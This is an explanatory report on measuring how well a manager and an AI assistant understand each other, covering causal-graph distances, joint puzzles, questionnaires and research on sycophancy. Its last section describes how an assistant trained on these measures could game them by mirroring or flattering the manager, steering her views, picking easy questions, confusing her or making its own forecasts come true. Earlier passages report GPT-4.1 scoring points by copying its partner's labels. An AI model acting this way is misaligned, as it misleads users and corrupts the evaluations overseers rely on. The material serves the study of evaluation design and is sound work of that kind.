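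The colleague can also count the differences in which variables affect which others, directly or indirectly. This comparison covers 12 ordered pairs, because "price affects delays" and "delays affect price" are separate claims. In both graphs, satisfaction affects cancellations. In the manager's graph, price also affects satisfaction and cancellations, while in the assistant's, delays affect them instead. The graphs therefore differ on 4 of the 12 pairs, which are the effects of price and delays on satisfaction and cancellations.

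*Graph edit distance* is the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other. It is useful when the two graphs have different variables, because adding or deleting a variable can count as a change. When both graphs contain all four variables, the changes are deleting P→S and P→C and adding D→S, so the distance is again 3. A reversed arrow counts as 2 changes (one deletion and one addition) unless the rules allow reversal as a single change.

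Those rules can decide the result. Suppose each side had drawn only the variables it used. Turning the manager's graph into the assistant's would then take five changes, because Price (P) must be removed and Delays (D) added. Some versions allow renaming, so one could rename Price as Delays, delete one arrow and finish in two changes. That treats the dispute about what is driving subscribers away as a difference in vocabulary. Once both sides have confirmed the definitions, the colleague should rule out renaming.

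### A reversed arrow

Neither distance accounts for how a difference would affect a decision. Suppose the head of operations thinks the price and the delays both make people cancel (P→C, D→C). The finance director agrees about the price but thinks the delays are a *result* of the cancellations (P→C, C→D), because the courier's vans drive further between stops when there are fewer subscribers. Their graphs differ by one reversed arrow, so the Hamming distance is 1. But the head of operations expects switching back to the old courier to reduce cancellations, while the finance director expects it to have no effect on them and thinks a price cut would make deliveries more punctual.

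Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, designed a distance to catch this. Write do(X = x) for setting X to the value x from outside, as the company sets its price. Imagine an analyst who has unlimited data and wants to know how this would affect Y. The analyst looks up X's direct causes in a graph, called its parents, compares cases in which those parents have the same values, and averages:

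$$p(y \mid \text{do}(X = x)) = \sum_{\text{pa}} p(y \mid x, \text{pa})\; p(\text{pa})$$

where pa stands for the values of the parents. If Y is itself a parent of X, the analyst concludes that X has no effect on it. The *structural intervention distance* from a true graph $G$ to another graph $H$ is the number of ordered pairs (X, Y) for which an analyst relying on $H$ could get the wrong answer in a world where $G$ is true.

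In their example with five variables, adding one particular arrow to the true graph gives a Hamming distance of 1 and an intervention distance of 0. Reversing one arrow also gives a Hamming distance of 1, but the intervention distance is 8 out of 20, the most that any single change can cause with five variables. The intervention distance between the head of operations' graph and the finance director's is 3 out of 6, whichever of them is right.

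The colleague should not always use this distance, because it suits beliefs less well than data analysis. Peters and Bühlmann prove that the distance is zero exactly when $H$ contains every arrow of $G$, however many others it has. An extra arrow does no harm in data analysis, because an analyst with enough data would discover that it has no effect. A manager who draws an extra arrow has no such data with which to correct it, and she may spend money because of it.

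The distance also misses the main dispute in the meal-box case, where the manager believes price affects cancellations and the assistant doesn't. Nothing on the list causes the price in either graph, so an analyst using either one would compare cancellations at $40 and $44 directly and get the same answer. The disagreement therefore adds nothing to the distance. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) deals with this by first checking whether each graph has a path of arrows from one variable to the other. If only one does, it uses data to measure the difference. For a company with two drawings and no such data, counting which variables affect which is simpler and stays close to what each side believes an action would do.

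### Drawing the other's graph

The colleague now asks each side to draw the graph it thinks the other has drawn. The assistant draws P→S and S→C for the manager. It has the main idea but misses P→C, her belief that some people who like the food can no longer afford it. The manager draws D→S, P→S and S→C for the assistant. She knows that it blames the delays but wrongly thinks it also blames the price for making people unhappy.

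| Graphs compared | Hamming distance (of 6) | Which affects which (of 12) | Intervention distance (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's own and the assistant's own | 3 | 4 | 3 if hers is true, 1 if the assistant's is |
| The manager's own and the assistant's drawing of it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The assistant's own and the manager's drawing of it | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The person and the AI disagree by 3, and each misunderstands the other by 1. If either had projected, submitting their own graph as their guess at the other's, their misunderstanding would have been 3. Each therefore avoided two thirds of the errors that projection would have caused.

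The two misunderstandings have the same Hamming distance but different consequences. The assistant has correctly worked out which things the manager believes affect which others, and is wrong about only one of the routes. That mistake could still matter if the assistant suggests a free dessert to make up for the higher price, since the manager would reply that dessert doesn't help people who can't pay. The manager wrongly expects the assistant to regard a price cut as a partial remedy, when according to its graph a cut would do nothing. Her drawing still gets a perfect score on the intervention distance, because her mistake is an extra arrow.

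Each pair of variables counts as one item, so the colleague can score agreed and disagreement items separately, as before. Both sides are right on all three agreed pairs and on two of the three disagreement pairs, so the average of the two scores is 83%. Three disagreements are too few to support a conclusion, but eight variables would give 28 pairs. The held-out pairs used after the talk should involve variables that never came up in it, such as the recipes and the sign-up discount.

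A mirroring AI would submit a copy of the manager's graph both as its own view and as its drawing of hers. Both distances would be 0, but she would learn nothing about the courier from the AI. There would be no disagreement items to score, and the colleague should report that instead of a distance of zero.

### Sparse graphs look alike

Most pairs of variables in a large graph have no arrow between them, and two people who leave the same pair blank count as agreeing. A graph with twelve variables has 66 pairs. If two people each draw eight arrows and have none in common, their graphs still match on 50 of the 66 pairs, or 76%.

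With this measure, an empty graph can score better than a partly correct one. Suppose the manager has drawn eight arrows among the twelve variables, and the assistant, trying to reproduce them, draws eight and gets three right. It has missed five arrows and added five wrong ones, for a distance of 10. An empty graph would miss all eight arrows but add none, for a distance of 8.

The colleague should therefore also report results for the arrows alone. *Recall* is the share of the real arrows that a drawing includes, and *precision* is the share of the drawn arrows that are real. The assistant's attempt scores 3 out of 8 on both, and the blank sheet has a recall of zero. In the four-variable case, the assistant's drawing of the manager's graph has a recall of 2 out of 3 and perfect precision. The manager's drawing of the assistant's graph has perfect recall, but its precision of 2 out of 3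 shows that she credited the assistant with a belief it doesn't hold.

### Strengths, signs and loops

An arrow is either present or absent, so it doesn't show how strongly someone believes in a cause. At the start, the manager gave a 70% chance that price was the main cause and a 20% chance that late deliveries were, while the assistant gave 25% and 65%. If each draws an arrow for every cause they rate at 20% or more, both graphs will have both arrows and the distance between them will be zero. If the cutoff is 30%, each graph will have one arrow and they will differ on both causes. The assistant's graph has no arrow from price, yet the assistant gave the price cut a 30% chance of working.

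To avoid this, the colleague can ask for a number with every arrow, such as how many of the 400 extra cancellations a month would stop if the price went back to $40. If the manager says 300 and the assistant says 50, they clearly disagree, even though both drew the arrow. Each can then also guess the other's number.

Signs matter for the same reason. Two managers may both draw P→S, one because a higher price annoys people and the other because it makes the food seem better. The Hamming distance between their graphs is zero, but one would cut the price and the other might raise it again. In Schaffernicht and Groesser's version of the distance ratio, two arrows with opposite signs count as a difference of 2 and a missing arrow as 1. That seems right, since someone who sees no effect is closer to either manager than the managers are to each other.

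Graphs with loops are harder to compare. Late boxes may make people cancel, and cancellations may make the remaining boxes later by spreading the vans' stops further apart. The intervention distance applies only to graphs without loops, so the colleague can't use it here without dating the variables, so that delays in March affect cancellations in April, which affect delays in May. Schaffernicht and Groesser also object that counting arrows treats them all as equally important. Removing one arrow can break a loop and change how a person expects the whole business to behave, but the distance ratio will hardly change. The colleague can list the loops in each graph and ask each side whether it thinks the other believes in them.

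### Graphs that nobody uses

A graph may match what the manager or the assistant would draw but have little to do with what either would decide. For example, in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025), researchers constructed a graph of how values influence one another in two models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, then asked each model to draw its own. The models' graphs described their values no better than the researchers' graph did. Both models are old and tiny by current standards, but the result is a reason not to assume a graph is accurate because the model drew it of itself.

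What-if questions can test whether a graph matches a side's other beliefs. The manager's graph has no arrow from delays, which implies that going back to the old courier would not affect cancellations. Yet she gave the switch a 25% chance of cutting them by a fifth. Either her graph leaves out a weaker belief or she had something else in mind, and the colleague should ask her which. Her answer would not settle whether delays actually cause cancellations, which only an outcome can show.

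The colleague can also edit the assistant's graph. If the assistant writes its graph before giving advice, as *CauProphet* requires, the colleague can have it continue from that graph thirty times with the arrow D→S and thirty times with the arrow deleted. If it recommends the old courier equally often in both cases, the written graph has little influence on its advice. The manager could then draw that graph perfectly and still be unable to predict the assistant's recommendation.

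### How reliably language models draw and use causal graphs

The most detailed recent evidence suggests that models draw too many arrows. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) used about 2.5 million questions to ask 12 openly available models whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair in six published graphs. The models were given the variables' names and sometimes their definitions, but no data. Recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. On a graph about COVID, the larger models found 55% of the real arrows on average (recall), and 41% of the arrows they drew were real (precision). On the largest graph, with 186 variables, fewer than 2% of the arrows they drew were real.

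Many of the false arrows joined variables that are related. In the chain from exposure to a virus, to infection, to a positive test, exposure affects the test only through infection. The models called 40.0% of these indirect links direct. They also accepted 36.0% of links presented in reverse, compared with 28.2% of other false links. In more than 80% of their mistakes on indirect and reversed links, they stated a confidence of at least 80%. Agreement between answers to differently worded prompts looked like a better guide to which arrows to trust, but its advantage wasn't statistically significant.

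In the meal-box comparison, if the assistant believes D→S→C but a pairwise question leads it to add a direct arrow, D→C, the manager will lose a point for leaving out an arrow that doesn't reflect the assistant's view. Another reason to report the count of which variables affect which is that the extra arrow doesn't change it, since delays already affect cancellations through satisfaction. Reversed arrows can still distort that count, so the colleague should ask about both directions in a single question.

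These models had at most 72 billion parameters, and Kumar and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial systems. The published graphs may also contain mistakes. The study divides the Hamming distance by the number of *ordered* pairs, which matters when comparing its results with others. By that measure, the manager and assistant's 3 out of 6 would become 3 out of 12, or 25%.

Reasoning about a finished graph is a different skill from drawing one. *CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, all now old, on 20 kinds of task with ready-made graphs, from finding an arrow to working out whether data could identify an effect. GPT-4 got 60.5% right and the others about 40%, and the scores depended heavily on the form of the question. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) reported that ChatGPT, DeepSeek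 and Gemini could correctly identify causes in diagrams that philosophers still argue about. Vervoort and Nikolaev had to propose their own definition of a cause to mark the answers, so a philosopher who rejects that definition might mark them differently.

There seems to be no published study that compares a person's causal graph with that of an AI working on the same problem, or that asks each to draw the other's. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) comes close. It has models discover a hidden causal structure, a task that Edmonds and co-workers gave to people in a 2018 study. Those people succeeded 65% of the time, but the paper compares them with the models only on success rates, not on graphs. The company would therefore have no outside figure for judging whether a distance of 1 is small. It can get a baseline by having the manager draw her own graph again a week later, before the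 talk. If her two drawings differ by 1, the assistant's drawing of her graph is as close as her own second attempt.

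## Joint tasks and questionnaires

The colleague can also test the manager and the assistant without asking for their beliefs, by giving them a job that neither can finish alone. Each has information the other lacks, so they can't finish if the assistant only agrees with the manager. A questionnaire is even quicker, since the manager rates how well the assistant understands her. Neither method compares what one side believes with what the other thinks it believes, so each needs to be paired with a check that does.

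### Tasks that agreement can't finish

Suppose new sign-ups fell before the manager joined, and the company later traced the fall to a faulty payment page. The colleague turns this into a puzzle. The manager and the assistant both learn that a rival launched and advertised heavily in the month sign-ups fell. Only the manager learns that callers kept asking how to pay, and only the assistant learns that most of the lost customers had already chosen a box. The shared facts point to the rival, but the two private facts together point to the payment page. If the manager blames the rival and the assistant agrees, they get the puzzle wrong.

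Psychologists call this kind of puzzle a *hidden profile*. *Consilience* (2026) describes a meta-analysis in which groups of people solving such puzzles talked much more about facts they all had than about facts only one member had. They also found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact. Groups of AI models seem to have similar trouble on a set of 65 hidden profiles cited in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026).

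In theory, solving such a puzzle takes some understanding of the other player. *PARLEY* (2026), a set of puzzles for pairs of AI agents, lists "perspective-taking" among the skills its tasks require, meaning that a player works out what its partner knows to decide what to tell it. But an assistant could solve the puzzle with no idea what the manager thinks, by pasting all its private facts into its first message. Many researchers therefore use pictures with no ordinary name, so that one player has to find a description the other can follow.

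### Common ground

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises the theory behind these picture games, which comes largely from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. *Common ground* is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and know they share. *Grounding* is how they establish that each has understood what the other said. One person presents something, such as "the spiral piece". The other accepts it by saying "ok" or carrying on sensibly, or else asks which piece that is, and the first person repairs the description. They move on once they understand each other well enough for their current purpose, and they try to reach that point with as little joint effort as possible. That is why people who keep describing the same odd picture to each other use fewer and fewer words.

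Common ground requires shared understanding, and each side must also know that the other has understood. Even the fact that the manager and the assistant disagree about the courier can be part of their common ground.

### A puzzle with and without a shared view

In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, a Helper sees a pattern of four pieces and tells a Worker how to build it. The Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and can't see the pattern. Forty people, half as Helpers and half as Workers, each played a practice puzzle and four more by text with GPT-4.1, now an old model. The same pieces reappeared in new patterns, so a pair could settle on names for them. In half of the pairs, the Helper also saw snapshots of the Worker's board.

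Pairs built the exact pattern significantly more often when the Helper could see the board, but they didn't improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition. In earlier studies, pairs of people who couldn't see each other's work made up for it by talking more. In this study, pairs without a shared view used about as many words as pairs with one, and they asked for clarification and repaired misunderstandings less often.

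Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people asked fewer questions over time because GPT-4.1 didn't build on them. In the chat logs, one Worker asked the model "is that right?", and it replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next piece. A Helper who had told it to turn a piece by 90 degrees had to tell it again in the next puzzle.

The people and GPT-4.1 hardly developed a common vocabulary. Most of the phrases for the pieces were used only by GPT-4.1, which kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would soon write "the checkerboard". When the two did converge, it was the people who adapted. As Worker, GPT-4.1 had an identification number for every piece, and some Helpers began to write instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0", although they had to remember the numbers or look them up. If success were measured by counting shared words,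 this would count as success, even though it shows only that the person had learned the model's labels.

The number of exact patterns is also a doubtful measure of understanding when the Helper can see the board, because the Helper can keep correcting the pattern until it is right, regardless of what the Worker has understood. The version without a shared view is the better test for the meal-box company because success depends on what the two sides tell each other.

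### Points for copying

Copying can raise a score even in a task designed to require communication. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, had vision-language models, which read pictures as well as text, play a game called PhotoBook. Each player sees three photographs and labels each one "common" if the other player has it too, and "different" if not. Three models each played 50 games against a copy of themselves, making 150 games of three rounds. Imai and colleagues compared them with records of people playing the same game, using four measures:

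- *Grounding efficiency* sets the score against the number of words and turns it took.
- *Content alignment* is how closely a description matches its photograph, as judged by software.
- *Lexical adaptation* is how quickly players stop adding new words when they describe the same photograph again.
- *Human-likeness* is how close the dialogues as a whole are to those of people.

| Players | Score (of 18) | Words per game | Turns per game |
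|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 scored almost as well as people, but its score fell from round to round while theirs rose, and it was slow to settle on fixed descriptions. GPT-4o-mini scored lower but behaved most like people overall. Descriptions that closely matched the photographs didn't predict a good score either. People's descriptions matched least, because they left out details both players already knew.

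Some of GPT-4.1's points came from copying. In 56 of 150 rounds, the two players' correct labels happened to be the same, for example "common, different, different", although their photographs differed or were in a different order. A player who copied its partner's labels in such a round could be right by luck. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points more in these rounds than in the others, out of a possible 6 for the pair. For people the difference was less than 0.1.

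To see how large 1.10 is, imagine a pair in which one player always labels correctly and the other describes its photographs when asked but then copies its partner's labels. They score 6 whenever the correct labels coincide. When they don't, the copier gets exactly two labels wrong, because both players have the same number of common photographs, and the pair scores 4. Pure copying by one player would therefore produce a difference of 2 points, and GPT-4.1's was a little over half of that. The imaginary pair would average

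$$3 \times \frac{56 \times 6 + 94 \times 4}{150} \approx 14.2$$

points per game, which is more than two of the three real models scored.

When Imai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a new prompt that told it not to reveal its guesses, the difference fell to 0.26. The prompt changed other things too, so that instruction may not explain the whole drop. The colleague can prevent the problem more reliably by having both sides submit their answers privately and giving them questions whose right answers differ.

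### Newer models

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested GPT-5 with tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. Two players took turns describing one of ten figures for the other to pick out, until each figure had come up five times. Pairs of people improved from 81% correct in the first block to 93% in the last, and pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56% to 99%. People paired with GPT-5 improved from 54% to only about 70%.

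GPT-5 coordinated with a copy of itself better than people did with each other, but did badly with a person. Jones and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model already interpret the figures in the same way. People mostly used comparisons such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 described shapes and angles. A measure tested only on pairs of AI models, as in Imai and colleagues' study, may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will do with the manager.

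The result can also depend on who describes and who chooses. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), people and GPT-5.2 matched pictures of baskets over four rounds, keeping the same roles and talking freely. When the model described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round, partly because the model sometimes described them in the wrong order. When a person described them to the model, accuracy started lower and didn't improve, and the pairs needed far more words. The researchers switched off the model's reasoning to keep its replies quick, so it might do better with more time. Still, the colleague should run a joint task in both directions, just as the other measures score each side's guesses separately.

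In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) paired GPT-5.5, the newest model in these studies, with itself on the same kind of task. When they told it only to be concise but informative, each pair used about 710 words a round. When they told it firmly to shorten its descriptions, they fell from about 59 words in the first round to 33 in the fifth, all of which the pair had used before. Accuracy was 97.5%.

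Zeng and colleagues doubt that these pairs had excellent common ground, even though they showed the usual signs of it. When two people reuse a short label, that is evidence that they have agreed on a way of seeing the object, but GPT-5.5 was following an instruction to reuse labels. Even a stable label can fail, as "dark round basket" does when several baskets are dark and round. Similarly, the manager and the assistant could both write "late boxes" all week without noticing that they define "late" differently.

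### A strong partner can carry a weak one

Suppose the colleague prepares ten old cases like the one about the payment page. Given all the facts, the manager solves 4 alone and the assistant solves 7. Together they also solve 7, the same score they would get if she accepted everything the assistant said.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* distinguishes *weak synergy*, where a team beats its average member, from *strong synergy*, where it matches or beats its best one. This pair, whose members average 5.5, has achieved strong synergy even though the manager may have contributed nothing. Beating the better partner is a harder test than matching them. In a meta-analysis that Poelitz and colleagues cite, teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But even a pair that solved 9 cases might only have caught each other's slips. Both partners would need to know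 about sign-ups to do this, but neither would need to know what the other thinks.

A model's general ability doesn't fully determine how good a partner it is. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models on 240 teamwork tasks and found differences of up to 11 points out of 100 between models of nearly the same capability. In most failures, the model had noticed the problem but didn't respond to it well. An assistant might therefore know that a manager has misunderstood it and still not correct her. A low task score would not show whether the assistant had missed the misunderstanding or noticed it and failed to correct it.

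Two additions to a joint task would bring it closer to measuring understanding. The colleague can pause the task halfway and privately ask the manager and the assistant which cause the other now favours and which facts the other still lacks. The colleague can also replace the assistant for the second half with a fresh copy that has the same facts but has never talked to the manager. If the pair does just as well, whatever the first assistant had learned about her wasn't contributing to the result.

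### Asking people whether they feel understood

A questionnaire needs no puzzle and no waiting. To find out what people mean when they say an AI shares their understanding, Liang and Banks (2025), in *On the Same Page*, asked 162 ChatGPT users to paste in part of a conversation that had gone well or badly. The users then described how they and the AI had seemed to understand the situation similarly, and how differently. Liang and Banks sorted the answers into eight dimensions:

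- *Fluency*: the AI grasps the user's words and intentions.
- *Aligned operation*: it shares the user's perspective, approach and goals.
- *Fluidity*: the conversation stays coherent, and the AI adapts to what the user says.
- *Satisfaction with outcomes*: its answers are accurate and meet the user's expectations.
- *Contextual awareness*: its answers fit the situation.
- *Lacking human-like abilities*: it takes no initiative and offers no view of its own.
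- *Computational limitation*: technical limits stop it from doing something.
- *Suspicion*: the user doubts its answers.

The last three came up only when people described a difference in understanding. Liang and Banks then developed and validated a self-report scale based on this work, published as *Perceived Shared Understanding Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*.

The scale is meant to measure a person's perception. Liang and Banks say they are interested in how people interpret an AI, whether or not it truly understands them, and they argue that this perception probably matters more socially than actual understanding. A scale can be valid for that purpose and still be a poor guide to understanding. Validating it as a measure of understanding would require comparing people's ratings with how well the AI predicts what those same people think.

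Questionnaire scores may well differ from results on joint tasks. The "aligned operation" dimension includes sharing the user's viewpoint as a form of shared understanding, and one participant's example was that the AI had approached a problem as they would have. An assistant that mirrors the manager would score well on this dimension. One that contradicts her might score badly on both this dimension and "suspicion", since she would have more reason to doubt what it says. A questionnaire also measures understanding in only one direction, because asking the assistant whether the manager understands it would mostly test how polite the assistant is.

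### People prefer agreeable answers

The best evidence that ratings favour agreement comes from two experiments on personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 804 people imagined being the poster in a made-up dispute based on Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read an AI's answer, which at random either endorsed what the poster had done or sided with the readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had set up to be either agreeable or not. Participants then gave ratings from 1 to 7.

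| Effect of the agreeable AI on average ratings | Made-up dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief in having been right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

People also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more willing to use it again. They rated its answers higher, although those answers were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or how that person might see it. Cheng and colleagues asked about quality and trust but didn't test how well the AI understood anyone. Their results show that agreement raises people's opinion of an AI, but only suggest that it makes them feel better understood.

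Ratings were more informative in the picture games. After playing with tangrams, people rated how helpful their partner was, how far it took their perspective, how well it used their shared history, and how well it adapted to them. Human partners got the highest ratings on all four. A version of GPT-5 that Jones and colleagues had told to write short, humanlike descriptions came second, and the ordinary version came third. The three ranked in the same order on accuracy. In the basket game, people rated their AI partners below 3 out of 5 on average, and human partners between 4.25 and 4.88.

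The likely reason is that players can see a partner fail. In the tangram game, they learned after every turn whether the choice was correct. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel gets no such feedback, and neither does a manager who asks why subscribers are leaving. Even in the tangram game, 59% of people paired with the humanlike version took it for a person, although these pairs were far less accurate than pairs of people.

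### Feeling understood and being understood

Ratings measure whether people feel understood, which matters to the company because a manager who feels misunderstood may stop using an assistant even if it predicts her views well. Ratings are also quick to collect, so the company can gather them after every conversation and use the slower tests only where they are most needed.

The colleague should measure how well the manager feels understood in the same units as how well the assistant understands her, so that the two can be compared. After the talk, the manager estimates how many of her answers to ten held-out questions the assistant will guess correctly, and the colleague then has the assistant guess them. Suppose the manager tries two assistants, each of which agrees with her on seven of the ten questions. The first has told her she is right about the price and assumes she shares its view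 on everything they haven't discussed. The second has argued with her about the courier and asked for her reasons.

| | Agreeable assistant | Arguing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "It understands what I think and why" (1 to 7) | 6 | 4 |
| Answers she expects it to guess | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Answers it guesses | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Expected minus actual | +2 | −3 |
| Correct on the three disagreement items | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

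She rates the agreeable assistant much higher than the other. She credits it with two more correct answers than it gave, and it misses every question on which she and it differ. She credits the other assistant with three fewer than it gave, perhaps because she took its disagreement for a failure to understand her.

A difference of two or three answers means little for one manager. If the differences have a standard deviation of about two answers across managers, the average over twenty managers has a standard error of about 0.45, so an average of +2 would be hard to attribute to chance. The colleague should also ask each manager how well she thinks she can predict the assistant. People are easily overconfident about this, and in Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised volunteers' confidence far more than their accuracy. The colleague should first read the transcripts where the rating is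 high but the assistant did no better than the typical-person baseline, because nobody in those conversations had any reason to complain.

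## Using a measure to train an AI

A measure can describe existing assistants well and still fail as a reward. If neither of two assistants was trained on a prediction score, the one that predicts the manager's answers better has probably learned more about her. But training on that score strengthens any behaviour that raises it, including behaviours that need no understanding, and tends to favour whichever behaviour raises it most easily.

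### How training on approval came to reward agreement

Developers train most assistants partly with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those choices, and developers then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether sycophancy originates in these comparisons. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although people were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

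"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Training an AI to score well on this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy but not others. Some sycophancy was also present before this stage of training, so human approval can't be the only cause.

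Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes a model agree more with users' mistakes. Suppose a model agrees with a particular mistake in a share $p$ of its answers. After light training of strength $\beta$,

$$\text{change in } p \approx \beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where the last two terms are the average rewards for answers that agree with the mistake and answers that correct it. For stronger training, assume that all agreeing answers get the same reward, one point more than all correcting answers. A model that starts by agreeing 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 76% at $\beta = 2$. If corrections score higher, the same training reduces agreement.

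To see how often agreeing with a user's mistake scores higher than correcting it, the researchers took factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

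Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from rising, which in the example is one point. But the developer needs to know which claims are false and have software that detects agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that training may exploit the detector's errors, since a model can convey agreement through selective framing.

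OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta re-examined human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) and found a weaker preference for agreement than is usually described. In three datasets, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. On mistaken moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so the effect depends on which comparisons a developer uses.

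AI judges can introduce sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking guides for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness, chosen as likely to favour sycophancy. Their instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained copies of a small Llama model on each guide, and other copies on guides that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%. The difference was 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and grew throughout training. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. It does suggest that a company should read the marking guide before asking an AI judge to reward "understanding the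 user".

### The cheapest way to earn each reward

Suppose the meal-box company trains its assistant on many conversations with managers, each followed by ten yes-or-no questions. Before the conversation, a typical manager would get five right and the assistant would get eight. They would give the same answer to seven. An honest assistant explains its evidence and persuades her on two of the three questions where they differ. She then gets seven right, and they agree on nine.

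| Reward | Honest assistant earns | Cheap strategy | Cheap strategy earns | Manager gets right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement after the talk | 9 of 10 | Mirroring her answers | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Her rating | 4 out of 7 | Flattering her | 6 out of 7 | 5 of 10 |
| Correct predictions of her answers after the talk | 8 of 10 | Steering her towards predictable views | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
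| Its own accuracy about events | 8 of 10 | Ignoring her | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Improvement in her accuracy | 2 more right | Choosing easy questions | 4 more right, on other questions | 5 of 10 |

Rewarding agreement, as the distance penalty in the sensemaking objective does, also rewards an assistant for persuading the manager to adopt its view. Persuasion is less reliable than copying the manager's view, which always produces agreement.

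Ratings may favour agreement most when people judge answers to their own questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent judges, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will prefer an answer that shares it. They don't test this. Extra raters help only if their biases differ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 paper on how working conditions affect raters, points out that checking raters against one another may not remove a bias they share. (The paper concerns a different bias, but a common liking for agreement would pass the same check.)

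Proper scoring rules make it best for an AI to report its real probabilities, but an AI that talks to the person can also improve its score by steering them toward views that are easier to predict. If the manager is 60% likely to blame the price for a given problem, the best expected Brier score is 0.24. If the assistant convinces her that the price explains nearly everything, and she becomes 95% likely to blame it, the best expected score improves to about 0.05.

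Even without such training, information that helps an assistant predict a person can make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Giving the models someone else's profile made little difference.

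Rewarding the assistant for forecasting events accurately gives it no reason to explain anything to the manager. The assistant should still learn to listen if managers often know something useful. But if it can't tell good advice from bad, it may score higher by discounting all of it. An assistant that can issue vouchers could also make its own forecasts about cancellations come true.

Improvement in the manager's accuracy comes closest to what the company wants. The assistant can still raise it by teaching her how many boxes were late in March, which she could have looked up, and avoiding the argument about the price. If the assistant talks to her before the first round of questions, it can also confuse her then, which lowers her starting accuracy and makes her later improvement look larger. It also gets full credit for persuading her of a true conclusion by presenting only the evidence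 that supports it.

### Repairs and their costs

To prevent steering, the company can score the assistant's predictions against the views managers recorded before the conversation, since nothing said in it can change that record. The assistant must not be able to read the record. This score doesn't reward the assistant for noticing that a manager has changed her mind, so the company has to test that separately.

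Scoring held-out disagreement items removes the reward for projection. It also makes the reward noisier, since only three questions in ten are disagreements here. Agreed items must stay in the average, because otherwise an assistant could score well by always guessing the opposite of its own view. Training can also change the assistant's own views. Every manager believes that doubling the price would lose subscribers, so the assistant might come to deny it, creating a disagreement it can predict perfectly. The company can prevent this by taking the assistant's "own views" from a frozen copy made before training.

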